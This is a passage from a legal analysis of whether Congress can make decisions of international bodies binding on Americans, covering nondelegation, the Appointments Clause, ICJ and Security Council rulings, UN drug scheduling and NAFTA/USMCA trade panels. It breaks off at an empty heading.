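If the parties had moved the methyl bromide deadline from 2005 to 2003, the general rule would have required EPA to speed up its phaseout, while the 1998 provision would have forbidden it. A court would probably have applied the 1998 provision because it was later and more specific.

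The 2005 ban itself came from an adjustment, on which the Senate never voted. The D.C. Circuit applied the ban without questioning its validity, but the case did not test dynamic incorporation, because Congress already knew the schedule when it adopted it in the 1998 law, a year after the parties agreed to it. Knox pointed out that a lawsuit over a new adjustment would be more difficult. A court could hardly call adjustments political commitments when the Protocol makes them binding, and the constitutional questions that the judges avoided in 2006 would arise again.

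### Judgments of the International Court of Justice

Two years later, in *Medellin v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court took up much of the question that Judge Edwards had left open. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, where police had not told him that he could ask them to notify his consulate. In 2004, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans in this way. It required the United States to provide review of their convictions and sentences, by whatever means it chose, even where state rules barred a claim because the prisoner had raised it too late. Texas had such a rule and applied it to Medellín.

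The justices focused on the wording of the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. They read this as a promise that a country's political branches would act later, not as an order to its judges. If a country refuses to comply, the Charter's remedy is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If American courts had to enforce the judgments automatically, the United States could not use that veto to block enforcement.

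The three dissenting justices would have weighed several factors to decide whether a particular judgment was enforceable. They also worried about some 70 other treaties under which the United States had agreed to submit disputes to the International Court. The majority objected that, under the dissenters' approach, senators voting on a treaty could never be sure what effect it would have.

President George W. Bush had also instructed state courts to give effect to the judgment. The Supreme Court held that he could not make the judgment domestic law on his own, because Congress is responsible for implementing treaties that are not self-executing. A president who wants to impose duties on Americans to carry out an international body's decision therefore needs authority from another source, such as the powers Congress granted in the oil statute and the UN Participation Act.

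### Security Council resolutions

The courts had taken a similar approach to the Security Council three decades earlier. In 1971, the Council called on all states to avoid dealings with South Africa that might entrench its illegal occupation of Namibia. US Commerce Department officials later met South African officials to discuss seal harvesting in Namibia, because an American company wanted permission to import the furs. State Department officials warned that approving the imports would violate US international obligations. Plaintiffs, including Americans whom South Africa had barred from Namibia, asked a court to stop the contacts and block any approval.

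The plaintiffs lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the resolution bound the United States, but held that private citizens could not enforce it in court without implementing legislation. The resolution's provisions called on governments to act and did not give rights to individuals. The judges also considered "entrench" a diplomatic standard that American courts had no experience in applying.

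This ruling was also narrow. The court expressly left open whether any Security Council resolution could be self-executing, and noted that the executive branch had not argued that this one was. A resolution that required states to freeze a named person's bank account would at least avoid the problem of vagueness.

### When Congress passes a conflicting statute

If Congress clearly contradicts an international body's decision, American courts follow the later statute. The main ruling on this point is the D.C. Circuit's *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), which arose from a dispute over Rhodesian chromium. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Diggs v. Schultz* describes the suit, which the center brought for Black members of Congress, Zimbabwean exiles and others to stop imports that the Security Council had told every state to ban.

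The Byrd Amendment, the 1971 law that reopened the trade, prevented the president from banning a strategic material from a noncommunist country while the United States still allowed imports of the same material from communist ones. It did not mention Rhodesia, and the plaintiffs argued that the president could obey both Congress and the Security Council by banning chromium from communist countries as well or by taking it off the list of strategic materials. The court replied that judges could not force such choices on him, especially as the Soviet Union had supplied 60 percent of America's metallurgical chromium ore in 1970. It also found that everyone in Congress had understood that the amendment would put the United States in breach of its treaty obligations.

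The plaintiffs accepted that Congress can override an ordinary treaty but argued that, under the UN Charter, it could escape the embargo only by leaving the UN. The judges found no evidence that membership was all or nothing. "Congress can denounce treaties if it sees fit to do so," they wrote, and the other branches could do nothing about it. The Security Council reaffirmed the embargo in February 1972, after the amendment became law, but this did not change the result.

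A later treaty also prevails over an earlier statute if the treaty is self-executing, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Medellin*.

### How explicit Congress would have to be

The courts have not prescribed a formula for giving an international body's decisions domestic force. In *Medellin*, the justices denied that a treaty needs any "talismanic words" to be self-executing, and they accepted that a treaty could make a tribunal's judgments enforceable in American courts if this was consistent with the Constitution. They also cited statutes that do this, including one that requires American courts to enforce the financial part of certain investment tribunals' awards as if it were a state court's final judgment.

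Suppose Congress implemented the solvent treaty by telling EPA to regulate discharges "consistently with the treaty", and the council then lowered the limit from 100 to 80. A court following *NRDC v. EPA* could read "the treaty" to mean only the text Congress had before it, so the factory in Ohio could still discharge 100. The council's power to change the limit would support reading "the treaty" to include the council's later decisions, but the constitutional doubts would weigh against that reading.

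Congress could remove the ambiguity by defining the treaty to include "every limit the council adopts, before or after this Act". It could then require EPA to apply each new limit by a deadline and allow people to sue if the agency failed to do so. A court would have no plausible milder reading of such a statute, so it would have to decide whether Congress can adopt limits that the council has not yet set. If the statute only allowed EPA to apply new limits, the agency's own choice would create the factory's duty, and a court might still be able to avoid that question.

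## Can Congress give legal force in advance to decisions not yet made?

Congress often gives legal force to decisions that others will make later, as when it lets a federal agency write rules. Whether it can do the same for an international body is unsettled. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a statute that makes such a body's future decisions binding on Americans, so both sides argue from cases about presidents, federal agencies, states and private companies.

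### The intelligible principle test

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to others. It can be hard to tell when Congress has done so, because carrying out almost any law requires some choices.

The modern test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound on imports of barium dioxide, a chemical, and let the president raise or lower it by up to half to make up for differences between American and foreign production costs. An importer objected that only Congress could set customs duties. The justices upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow, which was to equalize the costs.

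The Supreme Court restated the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Judges look in the statute for the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. The statute's standards must also be clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them. The more power Congress grants, the more guidance it must give. It can leave the definition of "country grain elevator" almost entirely to an agency, but it must give more guidance on rules that affect the whole economy.

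The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lack of guidance only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the 2025 case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas without telling him when he should. In *Schechter Poultry*, Congress had let him approve industry-wide "codes of fair competition", which trade groups usually drafted, without defining fair competition. The Court has since accepted standards as loose as "public interest" and "just and reasonable".

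Suppose a statute makes the solvent council's latest limit binding on American factories. If the council were a federal agency, an instruction to keep river concentrations below a stated figure would easily satisfy the test. Even an instruction to set "an appropriate limit" might be enough if the treaty's purpose made clear what the limit had to achieve.

Several justices would prefer a stricter test. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that let the attorney general decide how its registration requirements would apply to people convicted of sex offenses before it passed. The Court upheld the law, but Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, argued in dissent that Congress itself must make the policy decisions that govern private conduct. In his view, Congress could then let others fill in the details, make a rule depend on facts the executive finds,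 or give another branch nonlegislative tasks.

Under Gorsuch's test, a limit that the council calculated from river measurements could count as a detail or a finding of fact. A law that let the council set "an appropriate limit" would probably fail, because it would leave the main policy choice to the council. The calculated limit might also fail, because Gorsuch had in mind facts found by the executive branch, not by an international body.

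### What guided the agency in Consumers' Research

After *Gundy*, some commentators expected a majority of the justices to adopt the stricter test. In *Consumers' Research*, six of the nine declined to do so.

Since 1996, federal law has required telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent, so a company that expected $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million. Congress had not set a rate or a cap. Challengers argued that the payments were taxes and that a tax law needs a numerical limit.

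Justice Kagan's majority opinion rejected any special rule for taxes. The statute requires payments to be "sufficient" to support the subsidies, which the Supreme Court read to mean that the FCC must raise enough money for the programs and no more. Other provisions limit what the programs can cost by identifying who may benefit and which services qualify. A service must be affordable and essential to education, public health or public safety, and most residential customers must already subscribe to it.

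The challengers also objected that Congress had defined the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the FCC would update. The majority saw no problem, because the FCC had to apply the same criteria each time. Defenders of dynamic incorporation can use this reasoning. Congress did not need to know in 1996 which services the FCC would subsidize decades later, and by the same logic it would not need to know the council's future limits if the criteria for setting them were already fixed.

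Gorsuch dissented again, this time with Thomas and Justice Alito. He thought Congress had to set a tax rate, or perhaps a cap, and noted that the rate had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025. He also accused the majority of rewriting the statute to save it. The majority made the criteria for choosing services mandatory, although Congress had told the FCC only to "consider" them, and for years the FCC had understood this to mean that a service need not meet them all.

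American judges could try to save a solvent statute in the same way, by reading the council's powers narrowly. But those powers come from a treaty, and the other members might not accept an American court's reading.

### When the decision-maker is outside the government

*Consumers' Research* also involved private nondelegation, the stricter rule against giving binding regulatory power to people outside the government. The rule comes from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The justices called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the companies they regulated.

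Congress responded with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. The justices upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the agency. A year earlier, in *Currin v. Wallace*, they had upheld a tobacco inspection law that took effect in a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved it. Congress had written the whole rule, and the growers decided only whether it would apply.

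The FCC relied on a private nonprofit company, owned by an association of telecommunications carriers, to run the fund and estimate its costs. The challengers said that this company really set the rate, since the FCC rarely changed its figures. The Supreme Court found that the FCC was in control because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and barred it from making policy. The majority added that how often the FCC changed the figures did not matter, because the company's recommendations could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

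The challengers also objected to approval by silence. Once the FCC published a rate, it was "deemed approved" if the agency did nothing for 14 days. The majority replied that the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the rate before the 14 days began, so the waiting period only gave the agency a chance to change its mind.

*Consumers' Research* therefore supports a statute under which the solvent council recommends a limit of 80 and the limit becomes law only if EPA approves it, even if EPA approves every limit the council recommends. The case gives much less support to a statute under which the council's limit becomes law unless EPA objects within 14 days, because EPA might never have looked at the limit.

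It is also unclear whether the private nondelegation rule covers international bodies like the solvent council, whose members are governments, not companies. The concern about adverse interests could still apply to them. A country whose factories compete with Ohio's might vote for a limit because older American plants would struggle to meet it. The rule may not last in its present form. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority in *Consumers' Research*, wrote separately that nothing in the Constitution's text seemed to support a blanket ban on private delegation.

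### How much foreign affairs changes

Defenders of broad delegation often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The Supreme Court upheld the law and suggested that Congress could give a president more freedom in foreign affairs than in domestic ones.

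Justice Kavanaugh made a similar point in his concurrence in *Consumers' Research*. He wrote that the nondelegation doctrine had properly played "an even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy, because the Constitution gives the president some powers of his own there. Gorsuch agreed in a footnote to his dissent that delegations in those fields had historically raised fewer problems. The comment in the Harvard Law Review concluded that even justices who want a stronger doctrine might uphold broad delegations in foreign affairs.

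But this latitude exists because the president has constitutional powers of his own, which an international body lacks. The latitude would help Congress defend a law that let the president decide whether to apply the council's limit, but it would help less if the limit bound factories automatically.

Another part of Kavanaugh's concurrence may even count against the automatic version. He was troubled by independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss. He suggested that courts might apply a stricter nondelegation test to them, and that they might have to submit their rules to Congress for approval. The same concern could apply to the solvent council, because a president could recall the American delegate but could not dismiss the other twenty-nine.

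### Learning Resources and the major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents often use to impose sanctions. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent for a time. He relied on the Act's language empowering the president to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

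On 20 February 2026, the justices held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress has let presidents impose tariffs, it has used words such as "duty" and usually set limits. One statute, for example, allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days. The ruling left intact the president's powers under IEEPA to block or prohibit transactions, which are the basis of most American sanctions.

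The justices split three ways on the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an official has a power of vast economic or political significance.

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett | No | It applies, and IEEPA does not give the clear authorization it requires. |
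| Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson | No | It is unnecessary, because ordinary methods of interpretation lead to the same answer. |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign affairs. |

In his earlier concurrence, Kavanaugh favored an exception for foreign affairs because Congress usually means to give the president flexibility in dealing with foreign threats and says so when it wants to restrict him. In *Learning Resources*, he thought the exception should cover tariffs, even if they also have large effects at home, because a president can use them to change other countries' behavior.

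Roberts replied that the exception made little sense for tariffs, since the government admitted that only Congress can impose them in peacetime. He did not say how the doctrine would apply to other powers that affect foreign relations. Gorsuch thought it might have less force where Congress and the president have overlapping constitutional powers, such as those over the armed forces, but not merely because a president had a foreign policy purpose. He also read *Curtiss-Wright* narrowly, noting that Congress had chosen the goods and the two countries, and had required the president to consult the governments of other American republics before making his finding.

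Neither position has a majority, because Kagan's group did not need to address the exception. The justices who applied the doctrine also disagreed about what it requires. Justice Barrett saw it as a way to find a statute's most natural meaning and would accept subtler clues than Gorsuch, who expects Congress to be explicit.

A solvent statute that expressly covered the council's future limits could avoid this dispute, because the delegation would not depend on vague language. The major questions doctrine mainly threatens laws that refer to a treaty in general terms and leave officials to argue that the council's later decisions are included. Clear wording alone does not satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, however, because a law can be unconstitutional for delegating too much power even when it does so expressly.

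### Thomas's narrower doctrine

Thomas joined Kavanaugh's dissent and also wrote his own, proposing a different boundary for the nondelegation doctrine. He would apply it only to what he calls "core legislative power", the power to make rules under which the government can take someone's life, liberty or property. In his view, Congress can delegate its other powers, including those over foreign trade. He considered importing goods a privilege and not a right, so he thought Congress could let the president set tariffs.

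Thomas's evidence comes largely from the country's first years. In 1790, Congress let President Washington borrow up to $12 million at his discretion, and the next year it let him raise 2,000 troops. Thomas also relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who had attributed to the king many of the powers that the Constitution gives Congress.

Gorsuch answered that Article I gives Congress "all" the legislative powers it lists and does not sort them into two kinds. The founders often described powers over borrowing, armies and foreign trade as legislative. In the 1790s, the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to let the president choose postal routes because it considered this a decision for Congress, even though postal routes pose little threat to anyone's life, liberty or property. He also cited *Panama Refining*, in which the unlawful delegation covered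 foreign as well as interstate shipments.

Gorsuch added that even if Thomas was right about tariffs, a court would still have to decide whether Congress had given the president power over them. He also warned that Congress might never recover a power it had given to the president. No other justice joined either opinion.

Thomas's theory would treat the two parts of the solvent statute differently. A ban on importing the solvent would concern foreign trade, where his view is the most permissive of any justice's, so Congress could probably let the president impose it whenever the council called for one. A rule that exposed an Ohio factory owner to fines or prison for discharging more than the council allowed would fall within the core power, which Congress could not delegate even to the president, so Thomas would be among the hardest justices to persuade to uphold it.

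### Is a foreign decision-maker a special problem?

One way to defend dynamic incorporation is to argue that it delegates no power. The best precedent for this argument is *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). Under a 1948 statute, conduct on a military base or other federal land is a federal crime if the surrounding state makes it a crime, even if the state does so after the statute was passed. The defendant had broken a Texas law that was newer than the federal statute. The Supreme Court upheld the prosecution because it considered the statute a continuing adoption of state law by Congress, not a delegation to Texas.

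A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *United States v. Rioseco* (1988) to reject the argument that the Lacey Act gives lawmaking power to foreign governments. On this view, Congress made the rule when it penalized trade in wildlife taken illegally abroad, and foreign law only determines which wildlife the rule covers.

These cases support a statute that follows an international body, but the comparison is imperfect. The Texas legislature wrote its criminal code to govern Texas, whether or not Congress would borrow it, while the solvent council would set limits specifically to bind the treaty's members, including the United States. An elected American legislature had also written the rules that applied to the defendant in *Sharpnack*.

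Julian Ku and Curtis Bradley think such differences should matter to courts. In *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000), Ku notes that Congress can cut an agency's budget, the president can direct most officials, and judges can overturn an agency's rules. International organizations are largely free of these controls, and in his view the usual tolerance for delegation depends on them.

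Bradley, in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003), proposes that courts presume that an international body's decisions have no direct domestic force. The political branches would then decide whether to implement each one. American courts have largely taken this approach in treaty cases, including *NRDC v. EPA*. But clear language overrides a presumption, so this one would not resolve a case in which Congress had plainly adopted the council's future limits.

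Edward Swaine is less worried, pointing out in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004) that the nondelegation doctrine exists partly to prevent power from accumulating in one branch of the federal government, whereas an international delegation tends to disperse it. A student note in the Harvard Law Review, *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), argues that courts should apply the same test to international delegations as to domestic ones, so that a statute with an intelligible principle would survive in either case.

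The *J. W. Hampton* opinion somewhat supports this side because it refers to a principle for the "person or body" that Congress authorizes, without requiring that body to be American. Article I does not distinguish between recipients either. If it forbids Congress to give lawmaking power to a foreign council, it also forbids giving that power to EPA, and the Supreme Court has held that EPA does not exercise the forbidden power when Congress gives it sufficient guidance.

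Kavanaugh's explanation of the test suggests a reply that Ku and Bradley could use. He wrote that an official who follows an intelligible principle is not legislating, because carrying out a statute is an exercise of the president's executive power. The solvent council has no share in that power, so its choice of 80 cannot be an executive act under the American Constitution, however much guidance Congress provides.

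A defender of the statute would have to return to *Sharpnack* and argue that the council uses no American power, because it makes an international decision and Congress attaches a domestic consequence to it. This argument is most convincing when the treaty leaves the council little discretion, as when the council calculates a limit from river data. If the council can choose any limit it considers appropriate, it is hard to believe that Congress itself made the rule.

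Ku's point about judicial review is also strong, though a statute could partly address it. An American court could not annul the council's decision, but it could refuse to enforce a limit that did not meet the standard in the statute. Existing precedent gives neither side much support in the hardest case, a law that makes a broad decision by an international body binding on Americans and leaves no federal official any choice. Such a law could also conflict with separate rules about who may hold federal office.

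### Drug controls that follow UN votes

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 comes close to that case. It sorts drugs into five schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. Before controlling a drug, the attorney general normally needs a scientific evaluation from the health department and must make findings about the drug's dangers. Under section 811(d)(1) of title 21 of the US Code, however, if treaties in effect on 27 October 1970 oblige the United States to control a drug, the attorney general "shall" issue an order controlling it, without the usual findings or procedures.

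The main treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. It lets the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, add a drug to the treaty's lists by majority vote if the WHO recommends it. A country that disagrees can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision but cannot opt out. The American statute therefore covers a static set of treaties, those that existed in 1970, but the duties under them are dynamic because they grow whenever the commission adds a drug.

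In March 2017, for example, the commission voted to add U-47700, a synthetic opioid. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which exercises the attorney general's scheduling powers, placed it permanently in Schedule I in April 2018 and cited the treaty provision as its authority. The DEA had already placed the drug there temporarily in 2016, so dealers faced the same penalties before and after the UN vote.

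#### What the attorney general can still decide

The attorney general must determine whether a treaty requires control of a drug. If it does, he cannot refuse because he thinks the drug harmless, but he can choose the schedule that he "deems most appropriate" to carry out the obligation. The schedule affects the maximum sentence, which for a first offense of selling a small amount is generally 20 years in Schedule I and one year in Schedule V.

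The treaty narrows the choice of schedule because it requires measures, such as import and export permits, that American law does not apply equally to every schedule. In *NORML v. DEA* (1977), a case about marijuana, the D.C. Circuit held that the treaty sets only the minimum level of control. To go further, the attorney general must follow the ordinary procedures, including consulting the health department. In 2024, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel allowed more flexibility, concluding that the government could place a drug in a less strict schedule and use separate regulations to fill a modest gap between that schedule and the treaty's requirements.

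Congress kept more control over decisions under a later treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. When the UN commission considers adding a drug to that treaty's lists, the US health secretary must invite public comments and make a recommendation. The recommendation binds the American delegate in the negotiations, although the commission's other members can still outvote the United States.

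#### How the drug provision would fare

No appellate court seems to have ruled on whether Congress may tie drug crimes to UN votes. *NORML* concerned the statute's meaning and a drug that the treaty had covered from the start. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the attorney general's power to control dangerous new drugs temporarily, but that power depends on his own findings. The existing tests lead to different answers.

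| Test | Probable result for the treaty provision |
|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | It probably passes. The treaty allows additions only if the WHO finds that a drug is open to abuse and harm similar to that of listed drugs, or can be converted into one. |
| The *Gundy* dissent | Uncertain. Similarity to a listed drug looks like a question of fact, but the WHO answers it, not the American executive. |
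| Private nondelegation | Uncertain. The UN commission is not private, but the attorney general cannot reject its decision as the FCC could reject its administrator's figures. |
| Foreign affairs latitude | It helps only a little. The law carries out a treaty, but the president has no power of his own to create drug crimes. |
| Major questions | It probably passes. The statute expressly refers to treaty obligations, and adding one drug is a modest step. |
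| Thomas's core legislative power | It probably fails for sales within the country, since people can go to prison for them. It might survive for imports. |

The 1970 cutoff strengthens the government's position on the first test. Congress knew the treaty's criteria and voting procedure when it passed the Act, so it could decide whether they gave enough guidance. This argument would be weaker for a statute that also adopted future treaties.

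The strongest challenge would come from someone prosecuted for selling a drug that federal law controlled only because of a UN vote. The government can usually prevent such a case by making its own findings about the drug, either before the vote, as with U-47700, or after it. If the attorney general had found the drug dangerous under his ordinary powers, a court could uphold the conviction without deciding what legal force the vote had.

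## Can people outside the US government make decisions that bind Americans?

One objection to laws that follow an international body's decisions is that they give power to foreign members who were not appointed in the way the Constitution prescribes for officers of the United States. Another is that some treaties let their members change the terms later without a new Senate vote. Both objections are separate from the private nondelegation rule, and both remain even when a statute gives the international body clear guidance.

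### Who counts as an officer of the United States

Under the Appointments Clause in Article II, the president nominates principal officers, such as the attorney general, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without Senate confirmation. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the clause covers any appointee who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States".

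Suppose a statute makes the solvent council's limits binding on American factories, and the French government picks the council's French member. Her vote helps determine what a factory in Ohio may discharge, which looks like significant authority under American law, yet no American appointed her. Some lawyers conclude that the Appointments Clause does not apply to her, and others that she is not allowed to hold such power.

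The Justice Department took the first view in a 1996 opinion, *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress*. It concluded that a person must be an officer only if she holds a position of employment within the federal government that carries significant authority. The French member's position is not within the federal government, so she need not be an officer, however much authority she has. The department compared such cases to federal laws that give powers to state officials, whose jobs come from state law and who therefore do not become federal officers. It applied the same reasoning to members of international bodies who were not appointed to represent the United States.

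The department also had old precedents. Under the Jay Treaty of 1794, commissioners settled disputes between the United States and Britain. Alexander Hamilton defended the arrangement by arguing that the commissioners were "not in a strict sense" officers, but arbitrators between two countries. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), the Supreme Court held that a merchant whom customs officials had chosen to help value one shipment was not an officer because he had no continuing duties, even though the valuation bound both the importer and the government.

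These precedents concern temporary work, so they provide stronger support for a panel that hears one dispute than for a permanent council. The opinion would exempt both from the Appointments Clause because it treats employment outside the federal government as enough for an exemption. But it is the executive branch's view and does not bind courts, and an editor's note now warns that parts of it may be out of date. The opinion also acknowledges that giving federal authority to outsiders can violate the nondelegation doctrine or the separation of powers even when that clause does not apply.

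### The case for requiring an appointment

The law professor John Yoo argued the opposite in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998). His example was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified the year before. Inspectors employed by an international organization could visit chemical plants, and a congressional office had estimated that about 10,000 American sites might be subject to these visits. Another member country could also demand a "challenge" inspection of any location in the United States. A bill to implement the treaty would have made it illegal to refuse the inspectors entry.

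Yoo argued that the Appointments Clause both stops one branch of government from taking appointments away from another and lets voters know whom to blame. Hamilton explained in *The Federalist* that the president alone would answer for a bad nomination, and the Senate for rejecting a good one. Justices Souter and Scalia drew on this purpose in separate opinions in *Weiss v. United States* (1994), a case about military judges. They wrote that Congress can violate the clause without gaining any power, by letting someone whom the clause does not list make an appointment. Yoo reasoned that authority held by foreign inspectors is even further from the voters' control.

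The Justice Department's reading fits the words "Officers of the United States" more naturally, but it has an awkward consequence. If Congress gave a new board in Washington the power to set solvent limits, the board's members would need a constitutional appointment, while members of a council in Geneva given the same power would not. Yoo's reading avoids this, but would be hard to confine to international bodies, because state officials carry out many federal programs and private citizens can sue on the government's behalf under some statutes. Lower courts have mostly rejected Appointments Clause challenges to both practices. *Weiss* gives Yoo only indirect support, since everyone agreed that military judges work for the federal government.

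### What saved the task force in Braidwood

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a statute that works much like dynamic incorporation, although the body involved is American. The Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts, rates services such as cancer screening. Until 2010 its ratings were only advice. The Affordable Care Act then required most health insurers to cover any service with an A or B rating at no cost to the patient, and the task force has since given those ratings to more than 40 services.

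Braidwood Management, a Texas wellness business with about 70 employees, did not want its health plan to cover some of the preventive services that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended. It argued that the task force's members were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed. Both sides agreed that the members were not officers when they only gave advice, and that the 2010 Affordable Care Act made them officers by giving their ratings legal force.

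By six votes to three, the justices held that the task force's members were inferior officers, so the health secretary could appoint them without the Senate. He supervised them through his powers to dismiss them at will and to block their recommendations. The statute required at least a year to pass before a recommendation bound insurers, which gave him time to block it. He did not have to review every recommendation, as long as he could. He also did not need the power to force the task force to give a service an A rating. Because he could block its ratings, the members had "no power to render a final decision on behalf of the United States" without his permission.

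Court review would not have been enough. The Supreme Court explained that an officer is inferior because a superior within the executive branch can review her work. Letting factory owners challenge the council's limits in court would therefore not solve an appointments problem in the solvent statute.

#### If no American official can intervene

If the council's limit of 80 automatically became binding in the United States, EPA could not block it. No American official can dismiss the council's foreign members either, so the council would lack both kinds of supervision that made the task force constitutional.

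If the Justice Department is right, the Appointments Clause still does not apply, and the statute only has to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and the general separation of powers. If Yoo is right, the council's members are exercising the power of principal officers without Senate confirmation, and a court should refuse to enforce the limit. *Braidwood* does not settle which view is right, because the task force in that case is part of the health department. But its emphasis on a chain of command that ends with the president would help a challenger.

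Giving EPA a year to block each limit would help only partly. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court cured a defect in the appointments of patent judges, whom nobody could dismiss at will, by making their decisions reviewable. EPA's power to block limits might similarly make the council's members inferior officers, but inferior officers also need a valid appointment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a violation occurs when the method of appointment does not match the officer's rank or is not one of the permitted methods. The French member's appointment would have the second problem.

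A statute would be safer on both views if the council's limit had no legal force in the US until EPA chose to adopt it, because people who only give advice are not officers. Under the health department's existing rule for vaccines, its advisory committee's recommendations do not bind insurers until the CDC director adopts them.

### The binational trade panels

Since 1989, the United States has let people outside its government make binding decisions about US law on two kinds of import duty. Antidumping duties apply to goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices, and countervailing duties offset foreign subsidies. The Commerce Department decides whether there is dumping or a subsidy, and the International Trade Commission decides whether it harms or threatens an American industry. A company that disagrees can normally appeal to a federal court, the Court of International Trade.

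The 1988 trade agreement between the United States and Canada let a party to a trade case ask for a panel of five people instead of a court, as the Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998) describes. Each country picks two members, and the countries agree on the fifth or draw lots for which of them will choose. The panel applies the law of the importing country, as a court there would. If it finds that an American agency got American law wrong, it sends the case back, and the agency must "take action not inconsistent with" the panel's decision. No American court can review that decision, although a government can take a serious complaint about the panel's conduct to a second international committee. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) extended the system to Mexico in 1994, and its successor, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), kept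 it.

A dispute over Canadian softwood lumber shows how much power a panel can have. In 2002, the commission found that the imports threatened American producers, and the Commerce Department imposed duties. A panel eventually told the commission to find that the evidence did not show a threat. The commission did so ten days later, in September 2004, and the international committee upheld the panel's decision the following August.

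#### Four lawsuits without an answer

Critics said from the start that the panelists were exercising the authority of federal officers without the necessary appointment. They also objected that the panels took work away from federal judges. Law professor Jim Chen restates the appointments argument, which he first made in 1992, in *Arbitration as an Article of Constitutional Faith*. But according to the Congressional Research Service, most constitutional scholars who examined the original proposal considered it sound. Some argued that the panelists were applying an international agreement that had borrowed federal law, and so not exercising authority under "the laws of the United States". Others pointed to earlier treaties under which arbitrators had settled claims without constitutional trouble.

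Congress allowed constitutional challenges to the panel system because some doubt remained about whether it could shut out the courts completely. None of these challenges has produced a ruling on the merits.

| Filed | Challenger | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | National Council for Industrial Defense | A district court dismissed it in 1993 because only the D.C. Circuit could hear such a challenge. |
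| 1994 | Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports | The coalition withdrew it after the United States and Canada began negotiations. |
| 1997 | American Coalition for Competitive Trade | The D.C. Circuit dismissed it because the group had not taken part in a panel case or shown that one had harmed a member. |
| 2005 | Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports | The D.C. Circuit dismissed it in 2006 because a settlement had removed the duties in dispute. |

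The last case, *Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports, Executive Committee v. United States* (2006), came closest to a constitutional ruling. The D.C. Circuit had already heard oral argument when the United States and Canada settled their lumber dispute and the United States permanently revoked its duties. Congress had allowed challenges only "regarding a determination" by an agency, and the court held that it had no jurisdiction because no determination was left.

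The law makes it unlikely that a court will rule on whether the panels are constitutional, because only a company or group that has been through a panel case can sue, and the governments can end its lawsuit by settling the trade dispute. The panels' long survival therefore shows that Congress and successive presidents have accepted them, but it is weaker evidence that they are constitutional.

American lumber producers still want to abolish the panels. *USMCA Chapter 10 Binational Panel Review Should Be Eliminated*, by the U.S. Lumber Coalition, which has an obvious interest, repeats the Appointments Clause objection. In February 2026, a panel upheld parts of the American decision in another softwood lumber case and sent other parts back, according to PRIA's *NAFTA Panel Rules on Lumber* (2026).

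Trade negotiators may decide the panels' future before a court does. On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend the USMCA (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement remains in force but now faces annual reviews.

#### The fallback clause

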